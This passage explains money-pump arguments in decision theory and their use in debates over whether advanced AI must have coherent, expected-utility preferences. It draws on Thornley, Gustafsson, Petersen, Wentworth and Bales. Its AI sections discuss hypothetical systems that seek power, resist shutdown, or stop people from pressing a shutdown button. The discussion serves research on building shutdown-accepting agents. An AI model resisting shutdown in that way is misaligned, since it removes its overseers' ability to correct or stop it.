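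Gustafsson asks why people should not accept both views. The two never conflict for anyone whose preferences fit expected utility theory. If other preferences make it impossible to satisfy both, he takes that as a sign that those preferences are irrational. This argument works against someone who already accepts both views. But someone who judges everything from the start can keep A in the Upfront Money Pump, and someone who considers only the options still open can object that A was never a realistic prospect. Each satisfies the only view they accept, so the conflict between the views gives neither of them a reason to change their preferences.

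### Money pumps in a competitive market

In later work, Sugden turned from whether inconsistent people are irrational to how an economy should treat them. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, argues that transitivity is part of the idea of value, since if x is at least as valuable as y, and y as z, then x must be at least as valuable as z. But whether people's preferences are transitive is an empirical question, and experiments suggest that they often are not. When people face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time.

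Sugden describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which people listened to an annoying noise. The experimenters asked them whether they would listen again for a sum formed from the first three digits of their social security number, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than those below it. Sugden calls such preferences "merely arational". If a person can rationally value the noise at either $3.55 or $5.76, he sees no reason why it should be irrational to let an irrelevant number determine which.

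He also thinks that people can value being able to satisfy such preferences. On a hot day he buys a chilled sweet drink, although he normally dislikes sweet drinks and might not have bought it if it had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is unstable, but he has a stable judgement that it is good to be able to act on such preferences.

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, had already built this idea into a model of an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational. In equilibrium, the economy satisfies a criterion that, as Sugden later explained, assesses people's opportunities without referring to their preferences. Sugden suggests the result means that, under competition, money pumps are benign overall, even if people's preferences are unstable or incoherent.

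The example of the dean's office roughly shows how competition might help. If rival deans could offer the same contracts, they would undercut the $20 fee. At a cent a swap, the candidate would lose three cents per cycle instead of $60. Gustafsson considers a similar suggestion by Nathalie Etchart and replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. How much they lost would depend on how far the price fell and how often they traded. Sugden's criterion measures what people have the opportunity to get rather than this loss, so a low price for each swap counts as an opportunity even for someone who uses it to trade in a cycle.

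A claim about competitive markets also does not refute a claim about rationality. Gustafsson's argument requires only one possible case of exploitation, so competition among actual exploiters would not undermine it. Equally, proving that cyclic preferences are irrational would not show that consumers who have them need protection from the market. Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, contests the view that someone must override people's choices because their preferences conflict.

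## Whether advanced AI must have coherent preferences

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict behaviour rather than to criticise preferences. They argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, because a system that did not would needlessly lose things it values.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with someone who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because their preferences among cities are circular. Any consistent ranking of the cities would avoid this waste. Yudkowsky presents the example as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to the same core properties. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar claim in 2007, when he offered to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

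The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected utility theory.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI agents will fit expected utility theory.

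A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent's choices can fit expected-utility theory even if it never calculates a utility. People who argue that advanced AI must have coherent preferences often add that expected-utility maximisers are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

### What the theorems show

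Thornley denies the first premise. None of the theorems that people cite for it links violations of expected utility theory to dominated strategies in the way the argument requires.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
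| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms are open to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any mention of loss |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

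The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that advanced AI must have coherent preferences, but it does not apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Thornley finds that Omohundro also overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

Gustafsson's book contains money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley replies that these are arguments with disputable assumptions, not theorems, and that most writing about coherence theorems came before them.

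A reader of Thornley's post answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no round trip costs it money in total. If the agent would pay to go from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would not pay to go from the third back to the first, because the three prices would add up to a loss. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The reader acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move, and also assumes that the prices do not change over time. Schick would reject this last assumption, because he thinks the third swap in a series can be worth less to an agent that has already made two.

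### A policy for agents with preferential gaps

Thornley's main target is completeness, since an agent with preferential gaps does not maximise expected utility, even if it avoids losses. The simplest money pump against such an agent comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

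The agent does not prefer A to B, so it might accept the first swap. It does not prefer B to A− either, so it might accept the second. It would then have A−, although it could have kept A by refusing the first offer. But its preferences do not require it to accept either swap, and if it stops at B, the exploiter has only swapped B for A.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the chance of a loss. After turning down an option X, the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than X. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses to swap B for A− and keeps B.

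This agent looks back at what it has given up, like Schick's candidate, who notices before the third swap that he is about to pay for the contract he started with. In the standard pump, however, an agent with cyclic preferences strictly prefers A− to B, so it must go against that preference to turn down A− at the last offer and keep B. An agent with a preferential gap between A− and B can keep B without going against any preference.

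Thornley shows that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it uses backward induction. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. Now suppose the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so the agent must choose C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have moved on.

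With cyclic preferences, the proof fails at the step that uses transitivity. In the Upfront Money Pump, if an agent following Thornley's policy turns down A−, it must also turn down B, which it likes less than A−, and then C, which it likes less than B. It keeps A and pays nothing, but only by refusing C at the last offer, even though it strictly prefers C to A.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson agrees that a rational agent escapes the Single-Souring Money Pump, but thinks it does so by refusing the first swap. He starts from the premise that accepting both swaps is irrational. He assumes that if an agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. By separability, the irrational choice cannot be choosing A− over B, since A is no longer available, so it must be accepting the first swap. He also assumes that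 whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so accepting the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

An agent that reasons this way avoids any step that might leave it worse off and cannot leave it better off. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits this caution. The agent gets up to four offers to swap A for something else, and the dealings end once it accepts one. It prefers A to A−, A− to its souring A−−, and B to its souring B−, but has preferential gaps between the versions of A and the versions of B.

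The table works backwards from the last offer. The column for Thornley's policy applies his rule to Gustafsson's case.

| Offer | Cautious agent | Agent with Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: A for B− | Might choose either | Keeps A, because it has turned down B |
| Third: A for B | Accepts, because refusing might lead to B− | Might accept B, or refuse and keep A |
| Second: A for A−− | Might accept A−−, or refuse and get B | Refuses, because it has turned down A− |
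| First: A for A− | Accepts, because refusing might lead to A−− | Refuses, because refusing leads to A or B |

The cautious agent immediately pays for what it could have kept for free. The agent with Thornley's policy ends up with A or B and pays nothing. It never acts against a strict preference. It refuses the first offer because A is better than A− and B is not worse, which is a reason a cautious agent should accept.

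The pump also needs the assumption that if a gap remains after a small souring of one option, it also remains after some small souring of the other. Otherwise there might be no B− that the agent could rationally choose over A. Gustafsson defends this assumption on the grounds that whatever makes two options hard to compare should work in both directions.

Gustafsson's reply to policies like Thornley's concerns the fourth offer. Suppose the agent planned from the start to keep A. It did not prefer that plan to one ending in B−, and it rejected the B− plan only because another plan would have given it B. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about abandoning the plan to keep A and taking B−. He grants that this would make the earlier refusal of B look like a mistake, but denies that an earlier mistake affects what is rational now.

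Gustafsson also considers an agent that is certain how it will break future ties. It might seem free to refuse B at the third offer, since it knows it will keep A at the fourth. He replies that his argument for caution does not depend on what the agent believes, so certainty does not exempt the agent. Only a requirement to follow the tie-breaking rule would do so, and separability excludes such a requirement.

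At most, this shows that rationality does not require the policy. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can keep to a plan whenever it does not prefer to depart from it, and that doing so alone does not violate separability. An AI system could therefore follow Thornley's policy simply because its designers built it to or because training produced the habit. Gustafsson might still call the system's refusal of B irrational, but the system would not lose anything.

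### Whether preferential gaps would last

Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because of a proposal for AI systems that accept shutdown. An agent with preferential gaps between being shut down earlier and later would have no reason to use resources to bring about one rather than the other.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that an agent has a reason to get rid of gaps in its preferences. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni.

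Before any offers arrive, they can improve their prospects with a contract under which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they expect to get anchovy as often as before. This replaces some chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences will tend to commit itself to more complete ones, until it maximises a utility function.

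They acknowledge that John and David look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. They think this setup could still describe a system whose designer or training process shapes its preferences in advance. The contract may also fail if John and David disagree about which offers are likely.

The pair lose out because they refuse every swap across a gap, but an agent with preferential gaps need not refuse them all. If it started with mushroom and knew that both swaps were coming, it could accept both and end up with pepperoni.

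Sami Petersen proved a general result of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent rules out any currently acceptable plan that was strictly worse than another plan when both were available. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as preferred" contains a strict preference.

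The result also covers decisions whose outcomes depend on chance and agents that use backward induction. Petersen shows that an agent with preference gaps can still end up worse off than necessary if it uses backward induction with a similar rule that ignores the past.

Petersen's theorems do not show whether the gaps in the agent's preferences would keep affecting its behavior. In the discussion of the post, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth argued that the agent's behavior is what matters for shutdown, not which other plans it would have found acceptable at the start. If its plan involves the shutdown button staying unpressed, the agent might stop anyone from pressing it.

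Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay, because next time it might walk to the water. The comparison answers the claim that the mule has complete preferences, but not Wentworth's worry about what an agent does after it has chosen. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

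An agent's earlier choices can also limit its later ones if the agent does not foresee every offer. Suppose it turns down A+, a slightly better version of A, in favour of B, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. It must refuse, even though it does not prefer B to A, because it has already turned down something better than A.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect. It applies when options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. The agent's choice among the best options of different classes then always stays open. Many ordinary preference gaps don't meet this condition. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange would probably take the apple if it came with $1,000. They can compare that offer with both the plain apple and the orange, so the apple and the orange are not in separate classes.

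### What training would produce

Thornley notes that philosophers use money pumps to argue that agents are rationally required to satisfy the axioms, while writers on AI safety use them to argue that advanced systems will satisfy them. Gustafsson's argument supports only the first conclusion, because it needs just one possible pump, however unlikely. Whether advanced systems will satisfy the axioms depends on which situations they meet in training, what they lose there because of their preferences, and whether changing those preferences is the easiest way to avoid the loss. A system that loses something in the Single-Souring Money Pump could learn to rank A against B, or it could learn never to accept a worse version of what it has turned down.

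The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument as a forecast and rejects it. One gap concerns continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. This may look foolish, but the penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent has not accepted a sure loss. (On completeness, Bales disagrees with Thornley and suspects that an exploitation argument does work for predicting behaviour.)

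Bales also doubts that advanced systems would avoid every possible pump. Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's own preferences are consistent. A system loses nothing to a pump that nobody uses against it, and someone who wants to take advantage of the system could use false information or threats instead. Making a system's preferences fully consistent also takes computation and effort that could go into other abilities.

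An AI system that helps build its successor might have a further reason not to remove a cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor consistent preferences that rank A above C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would see as paying to make things worse.

Bales thinks the risk of exploitation would push systems towards conforming to expected utility theory, especially in situations they are likely to meet. Katja Grace (2021) defends a similar claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a tendency is much easier to defend than the claim that advanced AI must have coherent preferences, but it leaves room for an advanced system to keep some preferential gaps, particularly if it can easily avoid being exploited because of them.

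Even the original conclusion would support few predictions by itself. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have cyclic preferences, but it might value a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. If its utilities depend on time in this way, it maximises expected utility even though it pays three pennies to end up with an apple again. Gustafsson can reply that rationality does not permit anyone to care about such differences in timing for their own sake. A forecaster cannot assume that an AI system will respect that limit, and so needs evidence about what the system values.

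A tester cannot detect a preferential gap just by watching a system choose between two options. In Thornley's example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, the tester would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the agent might still choose the album. The tester would also have to start each trial afresh, because an agent following Thornley's policy would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone if it had just turned down the egg with the dollar. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the agent preferred the album.
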